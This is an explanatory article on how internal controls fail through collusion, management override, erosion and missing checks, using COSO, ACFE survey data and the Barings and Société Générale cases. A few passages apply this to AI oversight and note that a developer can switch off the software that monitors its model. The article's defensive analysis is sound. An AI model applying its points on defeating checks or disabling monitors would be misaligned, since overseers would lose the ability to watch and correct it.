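# How internal controls fail through collusion and management override, in companies and in AI oversight

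## What internal controls do and what they cannot promise

Internal controls are the routines an organisation uses to keep its money, records and conduct in order. They include approvals, counts, reconciliations, reviews, and rules about who may do which job. Most of the vocabulary comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private American body named after a 1980s inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting. Five professional associations fund it, representing accounting academics, accountants, finance executives and internal auditors.

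COSO published its framework in *Internal Control* (1992) and revised it in *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013). COSO cannot require anyone to use either edition, but companies do. The accounting firm KPMG's handbook *Internal control over financial reporting* calls the 2013 edition the "predominant framework employed in practice". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, adapted it for public bodies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), and a 1982 statute requires federal agencies to follow those standards.

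COSO defines internal control as a process that an organisation's board, managers and staff carry out to give reasonable assurance that the organisation will meet its objectives. Those objectives concern operations (including protecting assets from loss), reporting, and compliance with the law. Because the definition is more about what people do than what is written down, a company can have a thick procedures manual but very little internal control if nobody follows it.

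The process has five components. The control environment is the organisation's standards, its structures and the example its leaders set, from which staff learn how seriously to take the rest. Risk assessment means identifying what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives, including fraud. Control activities are actions, such as approvals and reconciliations, that reduce those risks to a level managers can accept. Information and communication means getting reliable facts to the people who need them, and giving staff a way to report bad news to those above them. Monitoring activities are the continuous or periodic reviews managers and auditors use to check whether all five components still work.

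### One purchase, four people

Segregation of duties is a control activity in which managers split a sensitive task so that no one person can both carry it out and hide it. Suppose a company buys fifty laptops at $1,200 each, $60,000 in all, and divides the work among four people.

| Person | Job | Second job, if joined | What that person could then steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Chooses the supplier and issues the purchase order | Receiving | Orders from a supplier that exists only on paper, signs for laptops that never came, and collects the $60,000 |
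| Warehouse clerk | Counts the delivery and signs a receiving note | Recording | Takes ten laptops home and enters them in the books as damaged and scrapped |
| Payables clerk | Pays the supplier's invoice | Recording | Pays the invoice twice, the second time into a private account, and books it as another purchase |
| Bookkeeper | Records the purchase and compares the books with the bank statement | Ordering | Buys at $1,500 a laptop from a firm the bookkeeper secretly owns, and spreads the extra $15,000 over accounts nobody watches |

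Before a company pays a supplier, the payables clerk checks that the buyer's order, the warehouse clerk's receiving note and the supplier's invoice agree. Accountants call this a three-way match, and many companies have software do it. The match is useful because a different person writes each document. If one person does two of the jobs, that person writes two of the documents and can make them agree.

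When different people do these jobs, a thief must recruit one of the others or hope they don't look. Mary Ellen Zurko, a computer-security researcher, gives the example of purchase orders. A phony order is easy and tempting when one person both creates and approves orders, but splitting the work between two people means that fraud requires a conspiracy of at least two and carries a much higher risk of exposure. Having a second person see the work also makes honest mistakes easier to catch. GAO groups the duties to keep separate into authority, custody and accounting. In the laptop purchase, the buyer has authority, the warehouse clerk has custody of the goods, the payables clerk has custody of the cash, and the bookkeeper does the accounting.

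COSO accepts that many organisations cannot afford four people for this, and asks their managers to choose an alternative control. In its example, a salesperson has to be able to change the price list, so someone unconnected with sales reviews the changes from time to time. In a small firm, the owner might compare the stock on the warehouse shelves with the figures in the computer.

The three-way match is a preventive control, which acts before the harm occurs. A yearly count of the laptops against the asset register is a detective control, which finds the harm afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally more cost-effective and work well against fraud. It adds that the value of a detective control depends on how quickly the problem is corrected. If a clerk took ten laptops and resigned in March, a December count would show that the laptops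 were missing but would not recover them.

Controls also differ in precision, COSO's term for how exactly a control catches what it is meant to catch. COSO contrasts a purchasing manager who reviews every purchase above $1 million with an automatic comparison of all orders against a master price list. The manager's review limits the size of the largest error, but it would not cover a $60,000 order for laptops. The automatic comparison would flag the bookkeeper's $1,500 price. The three-way match would miss it, because it only compares documents with one another and passes an inflated price that appears on both the order and the invoice.

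### Why the assurance is only "reasonable"

COSO is frank that all of this can fail. The COSO list of inherent limitations, meaning limits that every system of internal control shares, has six entries:

- the organisation may have set itself unsuitable objectives;
- human judgement can be faulty or biased;
- people make simple errors, and controls break down;
- managers can override controls;
- managers, other staff or third parties can get round controls by colluding;
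- events outside the organisation's control may intervene.

The first and last entries have little to do with how well anyone does the checking. An airline may aim to have 90% of its flights leave on time, and a hurricane will defeat that aim however good the airline's controls are. The other four concern the controls themselves. Every control depends on a person who counts, compares or approves, or on software that a person configured. That person may be tired, mistaken or open to a bribe, or may work for somebody who can give them orders. Adding checkers reduces the risk but never eliminates it, because they are people too. COSO therefore says that controls can provide "reasonable" but not absolute assurance.

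COSO's 1992 list of limitations also included cost, which the 2013 list omits. A company could pay a fifth employee to recount the laptops and a sixth to watch the fifth, but at some point the extra checks would cost more than the laptops.

COSO says that reasonable assurance does not imply frequent failure, because controls overlap and most people's daily work serves the organisation's objectives. But it attaches no percentage to "reasonable", and it leaves boards and managers to judge how much control is enough. That is a little awkward, because managers can also override the controls they choose.

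### Telling the failures apart

When money goes missing, "the controls failed" can describe quite different events, and each calls for a different remedy.

Collusion occurs when two or more parties who are meant to check one another cooperate to defeat the check. Suppose a supplier ships forty laptops against an order for fifty, and the warehouse clerk signs for fifty. The order, receiving note and invoice match, so the company pays for fifty, and the supplier and clerk split the $12,000 paid for the missing ten. COSO observes that people acting together can often alter records in a way the control system cannot identify. It also notes that employees can collude with customers or suppliers as well as with colleagues.

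Management override happens when someone with authority over a control bypasses it, or orders others to, for an improper purpose. The finance director tells the payables clerk to pay the $60,000 without a receiving note, because the supplier belongs to the director's brother. COSO lists motives other than theft, including covering up a fall in market share, meeting a sales target on which bonuses depend, and hiding a breach of a loan agreement. In one of its examples, a supervisor correctly puts a sale on hold because the customer's credit is bad, but the control fails because a manager who wants the revenue approves the sale anyway.

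To the payables clerk, an authorised exception can look identical to an override. For example, the warehouse floods and the laptops go straight to a branch office. The finance director approves payment based on the branch manager's count, writes down why, and has the internal auditors (in-house staff who test controls and report to the board as well as to management) review the decision. COSO calls this "management intervention" and considers some provision for it necessary, because nobody can design a procedure for every event. Intervention differs from override in purpose and openness. COSO says that managers who intervene for a legitimate reason generally do so openly and document it or tell the appropriate people, while those who override typically leave no record. Because purpose is hard to observe, telling the two apart in practice depends mostly on the record, which is stronger evidence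 when someone other than the person who wanted the exception reviews it.

Control erosion is the gradual weakening of a check through haste, workload or habit, without any decision to remove it. For example, a warehouse clerk starts signing for pallets without opening them in the last week of the quarter, and by spring nobody opens them. COSO describes this process but has no single name for it. In 1992 it wrote that procedures that once worked can become less effective or lapse entirely because of new staff, uneven training, shortage of time or added pressure. In the same edition, it attributed some errors to carelessness, distraction or fatigue. By 2013 COSO had replaced fatigue with "being asked to focus on too many tasks", which moves part of the blame from the tired worker to whoever set the workload.

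An absent control is a check that nobody ever put in place, or one that never covered the activity. The company has never asked anyone to confirm that new suppliers exist, so the buyer's fictitious supplier goes on the approved list. COSO's test for an effective system helps distinguish absence from erosion. Each part of the system must be "present", meaning that it exists in the design and has been put into effect, and "functioning", meaning that it continues to exist in daily conduct. By this test, the supplier check was never present, while the pallet count was present but stopped functioning.

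Erosion and override can be hard to tell apart. If the warehouse manager tells the clerk to skip this week's count so that the quarter's figures look better, erosion has become override, because the manager has made the decision for an improper purpose. An investigator who arrives in June and finds only uncounted pallets may not be able to say which it was.

### Are collusion and override the main ways controls fail?

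Writing on fraud often treats management override as a central weakness of internal controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), one of COSO's sponsors, subtitled its *Management override of internal controls* (2005) "the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention". Morrow's *Achilles' heel* traces the weakness to managers' ability to bypass the controls they design and run. *AS 2401*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on fraud for auditors of US-listed companies, includes audit responses specific to override. Mondaq's legal commentary *COSO 2013 framework boosts fraud risk assessment and prevention* goes further and says override is generally behind the largest frauds.

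COSO does not rank its limitations, and the order in which it lists them carries no information. The 2013 list puts override before collusion, a summary in the 1992 edition puts collusion first, and GAO moves unsuitable objectives from first place to last. COSO comes closest to a ranking in the chapter of *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* that defines internal control, where it says that people who collude can circumvent the system, but that if management is able to override controls, "the entire system may fail". Elsewhere COSO calls override "an often-used means of committing fraud". These remarks describe override as common and potentially very damaging, but they do not establish that it is more common than a missing check or a careless one.

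So "the main ways" is a claim that needs testing, and it could mean the most frequent ways or the most costly. Override could be rare but ruinous, while missing controls cause frequent, small losses. Collusion might account for a modest share of cases but a large share of the money lost. The reasoning behind COSO's list cannot settle these questions, though records of actual frauds can settle some of them.

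The same questions arise for artificial intelligence because the company being checked usually controls the checks. COSO wrote in 1992 that the chief executive should assume "ownership" of the control system, and noted that chief executives also influence who sits on the board. A company that trains an AI model typically writes its own rules on which tests the model must pass, employs most of the people who run them, and can switch off the software that monitors the model in use. Outside auditors and regulators may add a good deal, but COSO does not count them as part of an organisation's internal control. The division of duties inside the company therefore has to work even when the people who run the company try to get around it.

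## How much fraud involves collusion or override

The largest current collection of fraud cases is in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers occupational fraud, in which people misuse their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Between July and September 2025, ACFE asked examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. Each investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who the culprits were. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories.

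The median loss was $104,000 and the mean was $1,457,000. A few very large frauds account for the gap, so the medians describe an ordinary case but give little information about the frauds that caused most of the losses.

### What the examiners blamed

ACFE asked each examiner to name the main control weakness behind the fraud. 33% named a lack of internal controls, 19% override of existing controls, and 18% a lack of management review. Poor "tone at the top", the auditors' phrase for the example leaders set, and a lack of competent people in oversight roles were each named by 7%, and a lack of independent checks or audits by 4%.

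In its summary, ACFE attributes more than half of the frauds to missing controls (33%) or override (19%). These are different problems, and missing controls, reviews and independent checks together account for 55% of the frauds, nearly three times the share for override. Some of the missing reviews had probably existed once and lapsed, which would make them cases of control erosion, but the survey does not separate these from reviews that never existed.

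The override figure is also hard to interpret because it hardly changes with rank. Examiners chose override in 19% or 20% of cases whether the culprit was an ordinary employee, a manager, or an owner or executive. That is odd if they meant override in COSO's sense, since a junior clerk has no authority over a control to abuse. Some clerks may have taken advantage of their boss waiving a check, or examiners may use "override" for any successful way around a control. Managers committed 41% of the frauds, and owners and executives 16%. Counting override only in those two groups gives roughly 11% of all cases (a fifth of 57%), which is closer to management override in the strict sense.

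That 11% may be too low. Among frauds by owners and executives, examiners blamed override in 20% of cases and poor tone at the top in another 20%, together more than the 28% they blamed on missing controls. The survey allows only one primary weakness per case, so the split between override and tone depends on the examiner's judgement. If a finance director orders a clerk to pay for laptops without a receiving note, for example, one examiner might call it override and another might blame the tone at the top.

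The survey's list of weaknesses does not include collusion. When the supplier and the warehouse clerk split the money for ten missing laptops, the three-way match works as designed, and none of the listed answers fits very well. The evidence on collusion comes from a separate question about how many people took part in the fraud.

### How many people took part

One person acted alone in 51% of the cases, two people took part in 18%, and three or more in 31%. When ACFE asked who else took part, 48% of the answers were other employees, 29% vendors and 11% customers. The median loss was $200,000 in cases involving other employees, $240,000 in those involving vendors and $372,000 in those involving customers.

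The 49% of cases with more than one perpetrator may include some in which collusion didn't defeat a check. Two packers who steal from the same stockroom count as two perpetrators even if neither was meant to check the other. In the one-third of cases where the examiner blamed a lack of controls, there may have been no check to defeat. And 45% of the cases involved corruption, such as bribery or kickbacks, which often requires a second person because someone has to pay the bribe and someone has to take it.

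The figure also depends on who answered the survey. The share of cases with several perpetrators ranged from 33% to 72% across the eight regions and was lowest in Western Europe and in the United States and Canada. Because 43% of the cases came from the United States and Canada, a survey with more replies from southern Asia would probably have put the worldwide share well above half.

The survey can also undercount collusion. An examiner who catches a buyer who took kickbacks, but never identifies the salesman who paid them, will record a single perpetrator. Successful conspirators may also keep their scheme from being discovered, which leaves it out of the survey.

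### What these frauds cost

Losses rise steeply with the number of people and with their rank.

| Who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two people | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
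| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

The last column is the median loss divided by the median duration. The median duration was 12 months however many people took part, but groups did more damage because they took money faster. A group may be better at hiding fraud, since the people who should notice are in on it, but there is also a greater risk that somebody talks. These effects may roughly cancel out, though the survey didn't test this. By contrast, frauds by owners and executives lasted nearly three times as long as those by ordinary employees, and also cost more than three times as much per month.

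Medians cannot show what share of the money each group took, and ACFE does not publish those shares. It does publish each group's number of cases and mean loss, and multiplying the two gives an estimate. The means are winsorised, meaning the analysts replaced the largest 2.5% of losses with the value at the 97.5th percentile and the smallest 2.5% with the value at the 2.5th percentile, so that a few extreme cases would not distort the average.

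| Group | Cases | Mean loss | Cases × mean | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1,050 | $696,000 | $730.8 million | 24% |
| Two people | 373 | $1,490,000 | $555.8 million | 18% |
| Three or more | 631 | $2,798,000 | $1,765.5 million | 58% |
| Employee | 838 | $890,000 | $745.8 million | 24% |
| Manager | 845 | $1,183,000 | $999.6 million | 32% |
| Owner or executive | 333 | $4,198,000 | $1,397.9 million | 44% |

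Losses in the first three rows total about $3,052 million. Frauds by two or more people make up 49% of the cases (1,004 of 2,054) but 76% of the losses ($2,321 million). Groups of three or more account for all of that difference, with 31% of the cases and 58% of the losses. Two-person frauds make up 18% of both.

The last three rows add up to about $3,143 million. (The totals differ because examiners did not answer every question, and the rows for rank leave out a small "other" category.) Owners and executives committed about a sixth of the frauds and caused 44% of the losses.

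The 76% and the 44% overlap, because a fraud by an executive with two accomplices counts towards both. The losses also include more than stolen money. Where a fraud involved false financial statements, ACFE recorded the size of the misstatement, because the actual loss is spread over investors, lenders and others and is very hard to estimate. ACFE reported 101 such cases with a mean of $13,909,000, or about $1.4 billion in total, compared with $3.4 billion for the whole study. False statements featured in 20% of the frauds by people in executive and upper management departments, compared with 6% of all cases, so they probably inflate the executives' share. Capping the largest losses probably lowers that share, but the published figures don't show by how much.

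A more basic problem with using the 44% as evidence about override is that it is the share of losses in frauds by people who were in a position to override controls. Examiners named override as the primary weakness in only a fifth of those frauds, and ACFE publishes no separate loss figure for the override cases.

### Frauds in published accounts

Most of these cases are thefts, and most of the thefts don't require a senior position. False financial statements are more likely to involve senior managers, because they sign the statements and have the most to gain from good results. COSO sponsored two studies of this kind of fraud in American public companies. Both draw on enforcement releases from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those companies.

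For *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Beasley, Carcello and Hermanson (1999) read more than 800 SEC releases from 1987 to 1997 and found nearly 300 companies that the agency had accused of fraud. They drew 220 at random and had enough information to study 204. Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010) covered 1998 to 2007 in a second study with the same title, and included all 347 accused companies they found. The SEC had named individuals at 195 of the 204 companies in the first study and 342 of the 347 in the second.

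| Whom the SEC named | 1987–1997 | 1998–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 141 (72%) | 246 (72%) |
| Chief financial officer | 84 (43%) | 222 (65%) |
| At least one of the two | 162 (83%) | 305 (89%) |
| Both | 63 (32%) | 163 (48%) |
| Lower-level staff | 19 (10%) | 80 (23%) |

The row for "both" is calculated from the published counts. The counts for the two officers, 246 and 222, add up to 468, which is 163 more than the 305 companies where the SEC named at least one of them, so it must have named both at 163 companies. This row is perhaps the most informative, because a chief financial officer who refuses to misstate the accounts is one of the few people inside a company who can stop a chief executive from doing so. If the SEC was right, both were involved in nearly half of the later cases. Collusion and override are then hardly separate failures, because the people with authority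 over the controls are also the people who conspire. In 24% of the later cases the SEC also named outsiders, generally customers and vendors.

Some of the companies had few controls to override. In the 1999 study, Beasley and colleagues found officers holding incompatible jobs, such as both chief executive and chief financial officer, at more than 20% of the companies whose shareholder documents they could examine. An investigator might well classify this as a missing control.

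The 83% and 89% figures need some discounting. The SEC has limited resources and may prefer cases it expects to win, and Beasley and colleagues warn that it may pursue top executives more often than their subordinates. Being named in a release does not establish guilt. The releases include people whom the SEC accused of lesser violations, and most of them neither admitted nor denied anything. The companies were also fairly small, with median assets of about $16 million in the first study and $93 million in the second, and the chief executive of a small company is likely to be closely involved in the accounting.

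The cases are also old. Only 61 of the 347 companies in the second study issued false statements for periods after 2002, the year Congress tightened the rules on financial reporting. The Anti-Fraud Collaboration, a group of American audit, finance and governance bodies, published a later review, *Mitigating the Risk of Common Fraud Schemes* (2021). It identified 140 fraud schemes in 531 SEC releases from January 2014 to June 2019. Chief financial officers were the employees the SEC charged most often, followed by chief executives. These two positions also topped the list in the earlier cases, but the group gives no percentages, so its review cannot show whether senior involvement rose or fell.

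### Does collusion make frauds bigger?

ACFE suggests that losses are larger in frauds with accomplices partly because accomplices defeat the checks. But larger thefts may also require more people, whatever the checks are like. One person can pad an expense claim by $300, whereas moving $3 million of stock out of a warehouse takes drivers, a buyer and somebody to alter the records.

Investigators could produce the same pattern without meaning to. A company that has lost $3 million will pay for a longer inquiry than one that has lost $30,000, and a longer inquiry is more likely to reveal more than one culprit.

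Frauds by groups of three or more cost more than those by lone perpetrators at both the lower quartile ($65,000 against $12,000) and the upper quartile ($1.6 million against $250,000), so the pattern does not depend on a few very large cases. But the ranges overlap considerably, and a quarter of the people who acted alone caused at least twice the loss of the typical pair. Collusion is evidently neither necessary for a large fraud nor sufficient to produce one.

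The survey's design adds to the problem because each examiner described only their largest recent case, and 29% of them had investigated more than 20 cases in the past two years. If groups and executives tend to commit larger frauds, as the figures suggest, the survey overstates their share of all frauds.

### Frequency and severity

The frequency data only weakly support the claim that override is one of the main ways controls fail. Examiners blamed override in about a fifth of cases, or perhaps a tenth counting only overrides by managers, owners and executives, while missing controls and missing reviews together accounted for more than half. Because the sample favors large cases, override's true share of all detected frauds is more likely to be lower than higher. The evidence is stronger for collusion, since more than one person took part in about half of the frauds. The share in which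 they defeated a working check is certainly smaller, but nobody has published it. A reviewer should therefore find out whether each check exists and whether anyone performs it before asking who might conspire against it.

The claim is much stronger when measured by losses. In the 2026 survey, groups of three or more caused more than half of the losses, and owners and executives were responsible for 44% of the losses but only a sixth of the cases. The SEC named the chief executive or chief financial officer in more than four-fifths of American financial reporting fraud cases. These figures do not prove that collusion or override caused the large losses, and losses were also high where examiners blamed missing controls, with a median 43% above the overall median, or about $149,000. But controls that stop only a junior employee acting alone miss the people who, on this evidence, cause most of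 the losses.

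## How to find out who could defeat each check

To judge whether a check would stop anyone besides a junior employee acting alone, a reviewer has to work out who could get past it, which takes five steps.

1. List the assets and decisions worth protecting, such as cash, stock, confidential data and the choice of suppliers.
2. For each one, list the steps that authorise, execute, record and review it, and name the person who performs each step.
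3. Put the names and duties in a matrix, and mark anyone who holds two duties that together would let them misuse the asset and hide it.
4. Add everyone who can change permissions, edit logs or alter the control itself, even if they never touch the asset. At an AI developer, this would include whoever can switch off the software that monitors a model.
5. For each check, write down the minimum coalition, which is the smallest number of people or systems that must cooperate to defeat it.

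The list of assets comes first because a reviewer who starts from the existing checks will look only at what those checks cover and overlook missing controls.

### The matrix

The matrix shows how duties and powers would be divided at the company that bought fifty laptops for $60,000 if software performed the three-way match. "Job" marks a duty in someone's job description, and "access" marks a power that the computer system gives them but their job description doesn't mention. Execution has two columns because different people handle the goods and the money.

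| Person | Authorise | Hold goods | Pay | Record | Review | Change permissions or logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Job | | | | | |
| Warehouse clerk | | Job | | Access | | |
| Payables clerk | | | Job | | | |
| Bookkeeper | | | | Job | Job | |
| Finance director | Access | | | | Job | |
| Systems administrator | | | | | | Job |

The warehouse clerk once helped with the books and still has the login, so they can steal laptops and write them off. The finance director can release an invoice that fails the three-way match, and also reviews the monthly accounts in which the payment would appear. The bookkeeper both records and reviews, but this is less dangerous because the bookkeeper can't move goods or money. The systems administrator has no part in purchasing, but can give any account the right to order goods and sign for them.

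A reviewer who relies on job titles can miss people who could defeat a check, because the system may let them do more than their managers expect. Permissions also tend to pile up, because employees who change jobs complain about missing access but rarely about having too much. The reviewer should therefore get the list of permissions from the system and compare it with the list of current staff and their duties.

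| Check | Minimum coalition by job description | Minimum coalition by access |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way match | Two: the warehouse clerk, with the buyer or the supplier | One: the finance director or the systems administrator |
| Yearly count of laptops against the register | Two: the warehouse clerk and the bookkeeper | One: the warehouse clerk |
| Comparison of the books with the bank statement | Two: the payables clerk and the bookkeeper | Two: the payables clerk, with the bookkeeper, the warehouse clerk or the systems administrator |

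Defeating the bank comparison still takes two people, because the company pays through the bank's own website, where the systems administrator has no rights. But three pairs could now do it, up from one.

Only people who knowingly take part count towards a coalition. If the finance director releases a false invoice and the payables clerk pays it in good faith, the finance director is the only member of the coalition.

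### What a second person is worth

The size of the coalition matters, but it isn't the only thing that does. Suppose each of two people has a 1% chance of cheating in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that both cheat that year is 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000.

Colleagues are rarely independent in this sense. Suppose once one of them decides to cheat, the other is 20% likely to agree, perhaps in return for a share of the money. The chance that both cheat is then 1% × 20%, or 1 in 500, which is twenty times the chance if they were independent. If a superior can do the same thing alone, and is as likely to cheat as anyone else, the chance is 1 in 100.

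Adding approvers lower down does very little while the superior can still act alone. A third approver, who would also consent 20% of the time, cuts the staff's chance of success from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500, but the overall chance of fraud, including by the superior, only falls from about 1.2% to 1.04%. The risk also rises with the number of people who could act alone. The three-way match has two, and if each has a 1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is almost 1 in 50. A reviewer who finds someone able to defeat a check alone should usually deal with that before adding another approver.

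Reviewers rarely have real values for these probabilities, so the arithmetic is better for comparing two designs than for predicting losses.

### Barings: the duties were never separate

The London merchant bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 because of losses at its futures subsidiary in Singapore. Nick Leeson was the subsidiary's general manager and head trader, and he also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades.

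Barings had authorised Nick Leeson to exploit price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which should have carried little risk. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains that he instead bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices and hid the losses in secret accounts. The hidden loss passed £200 million by the end of 1994 and reached £827 million by 27 February 1995. Closing the remaining positions brought it to £927 million.

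In a duties matrix, Leeson would have had marks under executing and recording, and the minimum coalition needed to defeat any back-office check was one person, Leeson himself. Hiring another settlement clerk would not have helped much if that clerk had also answered to him. He may also have belonged in the last column, because Tony Shale reports in the magazine Euromoney that Leeson had developed and installed the back-office system.

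Barings' internal auditors reviewed the subsidiary in August 1994. According to IIA-Australia, a professional body for internal auditors, the auditors told senior managers that Leeson's control of both offices was an excessive concentration of power and created a significant risk of override. Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, told Parliament that the auditors had recommended taking the back office away from Leeson and that Barings had not done so (Hansard, 1995). From that point, the lack of segregation was at least partly a choice. The subsidiary's outside auditor, Coopers & Lybrand Singapore, still judged its controls satisfactory for 1994.

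Managers in London could have caught the losses without changing anything in Singapore, because they supplied most of the money. They sent it without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to known trades. On paper, Barings was lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up about £31 million in collateral. Clarke said that the information Singapore sent to support its requests was meaningless, and that managers should have discovered this if they had examined it. Some people were uneasy, and The Independent reported that in November 1994 the group treasurer suggested a visit to Singapore, then had to press for it again in January. But nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities at any point in 1994, so nobody could be listed as responsible for this check.

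The official inquiry could not establish whether Leeson acted alone, because legal obstacles kept it from getting some of the documents it wanted from Singapore. But its findings show that he didn't need an accomplice to hide trades from the back office.

### Société Générale: one trader got round separate departments

Société Générale, a large French bank, separated trading from the back office. An operations division processed the trades from Jérôme Kerviel's desk, and separate risk and accounting departments reviewed them. Kerviel was a junior trader on a desk with a risk limit of €125 million, but in January 2008 he built up a bet of €49 billion on European share indices. The bank's own capital was about €31 billion, according to the lower-court ruling reproduced in a judgment of the Cour de cassation (2021), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. The bank closed the position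 over three days and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after deducting the profits he had hidden in 2007.

*Mission Green* (2008), a report by Société Générale's internal inspectors, reconstructs Kerviel's methods. His desk's limit applied to its net position, so he entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel out the real ones. The inspectors found 947 of these. He chose kinds of trade that other departments would check late. For example, the back office confirmed trades with a delayed start only a few days before they began, and accountants reconciled trades with one of the bank's subsidiaries only once a month. He cancelled each fictitious trade before its check was due and entered another. Kerviel's first job at the bank was in the middle office, which records trades and carries out the first checks on them, and this may have helped him learn the timetable.

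The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud. They found that staff followed their procedures in nearly every case, but seldom looked further once he gave an explanation or cancelled the trade. In seven cases he supported his explanation with a forged email. A separate department performed these checks, but Kerviel could still defeat them alone, a minimum coalition of one, because staff relied on his word.

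The bank caught Kerviel because another department held a copy of the data that he couldn't change, which shows what a better check might look like. To avoid the monthly comparison with the subsidiary, he changed the other party on eight fictitious trades to a small German broker. On 7 January 2008 the risk department's system showed an enormous exposure to that broker. A support employee asked Kerviel about it, and later admitted not understanding his answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the risk department closed the matter. But the accounting department had received its copy of the data on 8 January, and a week later its routine calculation of the capital the bank needed showed the same exposure.

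Kerviel's job title would not have shown everything he could do. The bank intended only trading assistants to enter "provisions", which adjust the calculated value of a trader's positions, but its software let traders enter them too. The inspectors found nine false provisions, seven of which carried the identifier of Kerviel's trading assistant, who worked for the operations division and was responsible for the first check on him. The inspectors also attributed almost 15% of the fictitious trades to this assistant and suspected collusion.

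The judgment of the Tribunal de grande instance (2010), the Paris court that convicted Kerviel, records that the assistant denied any deliberate part in the scheme and that the case against the assistant was dismissed. If the denial is true, the assistant typed in what Kerviel asked for, and he defeated that check on his own too.

Société Générale had gaps similar to those at Barings. Nobody reviewed cancelled trades. After Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, the desk had no effective first-level supervision for two and a half months. Kerviel approved the March earnings of his own main trading account, and by the end of that month his hidden position had reached about €5.5 billion. The French banking regulator later fined the bank €4 million, partly because the units that made trades were not strictly independent of those that validated them.

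The courts accepted that Société Générale had not known what its trader, Kerviel, was doing, and his conviction is final. But in 2016 an appeal court in Versailles found him only "partially responsible" for the loss and cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million, citing deficiencies in the bank's oversight (Euronews, 2016). The case is a good example of one insider defeating existing checks, but the bank's controls were too weak for it to be a good example of an otherwise sound system failing.

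### When a team is too small

A company with three employees can use the invented probabilities to make a rough estimate of whether separating duties is worth the cost. Splitting a duty between two colleagues cuts the yearly chance of fraud from 1% to 0.2%, which saves 0.8% of the amount at risk. For $60,000 of laptops, that is $480 a year. An extra employee who costs $50,000 a year would pay for themselves only if a single fraud could take more than $6.25 million. This estimate leaves out the honest mistakes a second person would catch and the additional harm when a loss bankrupts the company. An independent settlements manager would have cost Barings far less than the loss that destroyed the bank.

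Larger organisations face the same choice as they grow. At Société Générale, trading volumes doubled in twelve months while the middle office was chronically short of staff. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the resources for control functions didn't match the amount of trading, according to Risk.net's *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. If a company separates duties but doesn't staff them properly, its written procedures may include checks that mostly aren't carried out.

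A small team should first separate the duties that together let one person take something and hide it, especially paying money and recording the payment. For the rest, it can use compensating review, in which somebody outside the process examines the work afterwards. In a three-person firm, the owner might read the bank statement every month and ring two or three suppliers to confirm what they delivered.

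Kerviel's methods suggest some ways to make such a review work. The owner should get the statement directly from the bank, so the bookkeeper can't alter it first. The review should include cancelled and corrected entries, and some of it should happen on days staff can't predict. When something looks odd, the owner should ask the supplier as well as the employee, and keep asking until the answer makes sense.

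Compulsory leave is another inexpensive option. Ethical Systems' *Case Study* on Barings notes that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American bank regulator, recommends that bank employees take two consecutive weeks off each year to guard against fraud. A scheme like Kerviel's needs constant attention, because someone has to keep replacing the fictitious trades. He took four days off in 2007. On four occasions a senior manager brought up his reluctance to take leave, without effect. Leave only works as a check if a colleague does the absent person's work and the absent person can't log in from home.

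The time between reviews should depend on how quickly losses could grow. A monthly review is probably enough for fifty laptops. At Barings, about a quarter of the eventual gross loss came on a single day. A trading business that can lose money this fast needs a second person to approve trades before they go through.

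## How collusion joins duties that were separated

A second approver is useful only if the two people don't collude. Suppose a supplier ships forty laptops instead of fifty, and the warehouse clerk signs for fifty. The supplier can't get paid for the missing ten unless the clerk signs for them, and the clerk gains nothing by signing unless the supplier shares the money.

### How people make the deal

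The dangerous step in arranging collusion is asking a colleague to join. Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic, that a colleague would agree 20% of the time, and that half of those who refuse also report the request. Someone who asks outright then has a 20% chance of gaining $6,000 (half of the $12,000 paid for the missing laptops) and a 40% chance of losing their job. If the job is worth $50,000 to them, the expected gain is $1,200 and the expected cost is $20,000.

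Maulidi and Muftah Ali (2025) make a similar argument in *A discussion of co-offending behaviours, social bonds and implications for auditing practice*, based on interviews with civil servants in an Indonesian regional government. They argue that people are less likely to propose a fraud when they are unsure that a potential partner is dishonest, because an honest partner may expose them. They add that one person's decision to join makes others more likely to join, so two offices with the same rules could settle at very different levels of fraud. Interviews in a single government are weak evidence for such a general claim, but the claim would explain why a new recruit to a corrupt office has less to fear from proposing a fraud.

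A careful supplier who wants a clerk to collude starts with a request that the supplier can later deny making. The supplier sends forty-nine laptops of the fifty ordered and promises the last one next week. If the clerk objects, the supplier apologises and sends it. If the clerk signs for fifty anyway, the supplier learns that the clerk will sign a false record, and the clerk's name is now on one. The next delivery is two short and comes with a gift. By the time anyone mentions money, a clerk who wants to refuse has to explain the earlier signatures.

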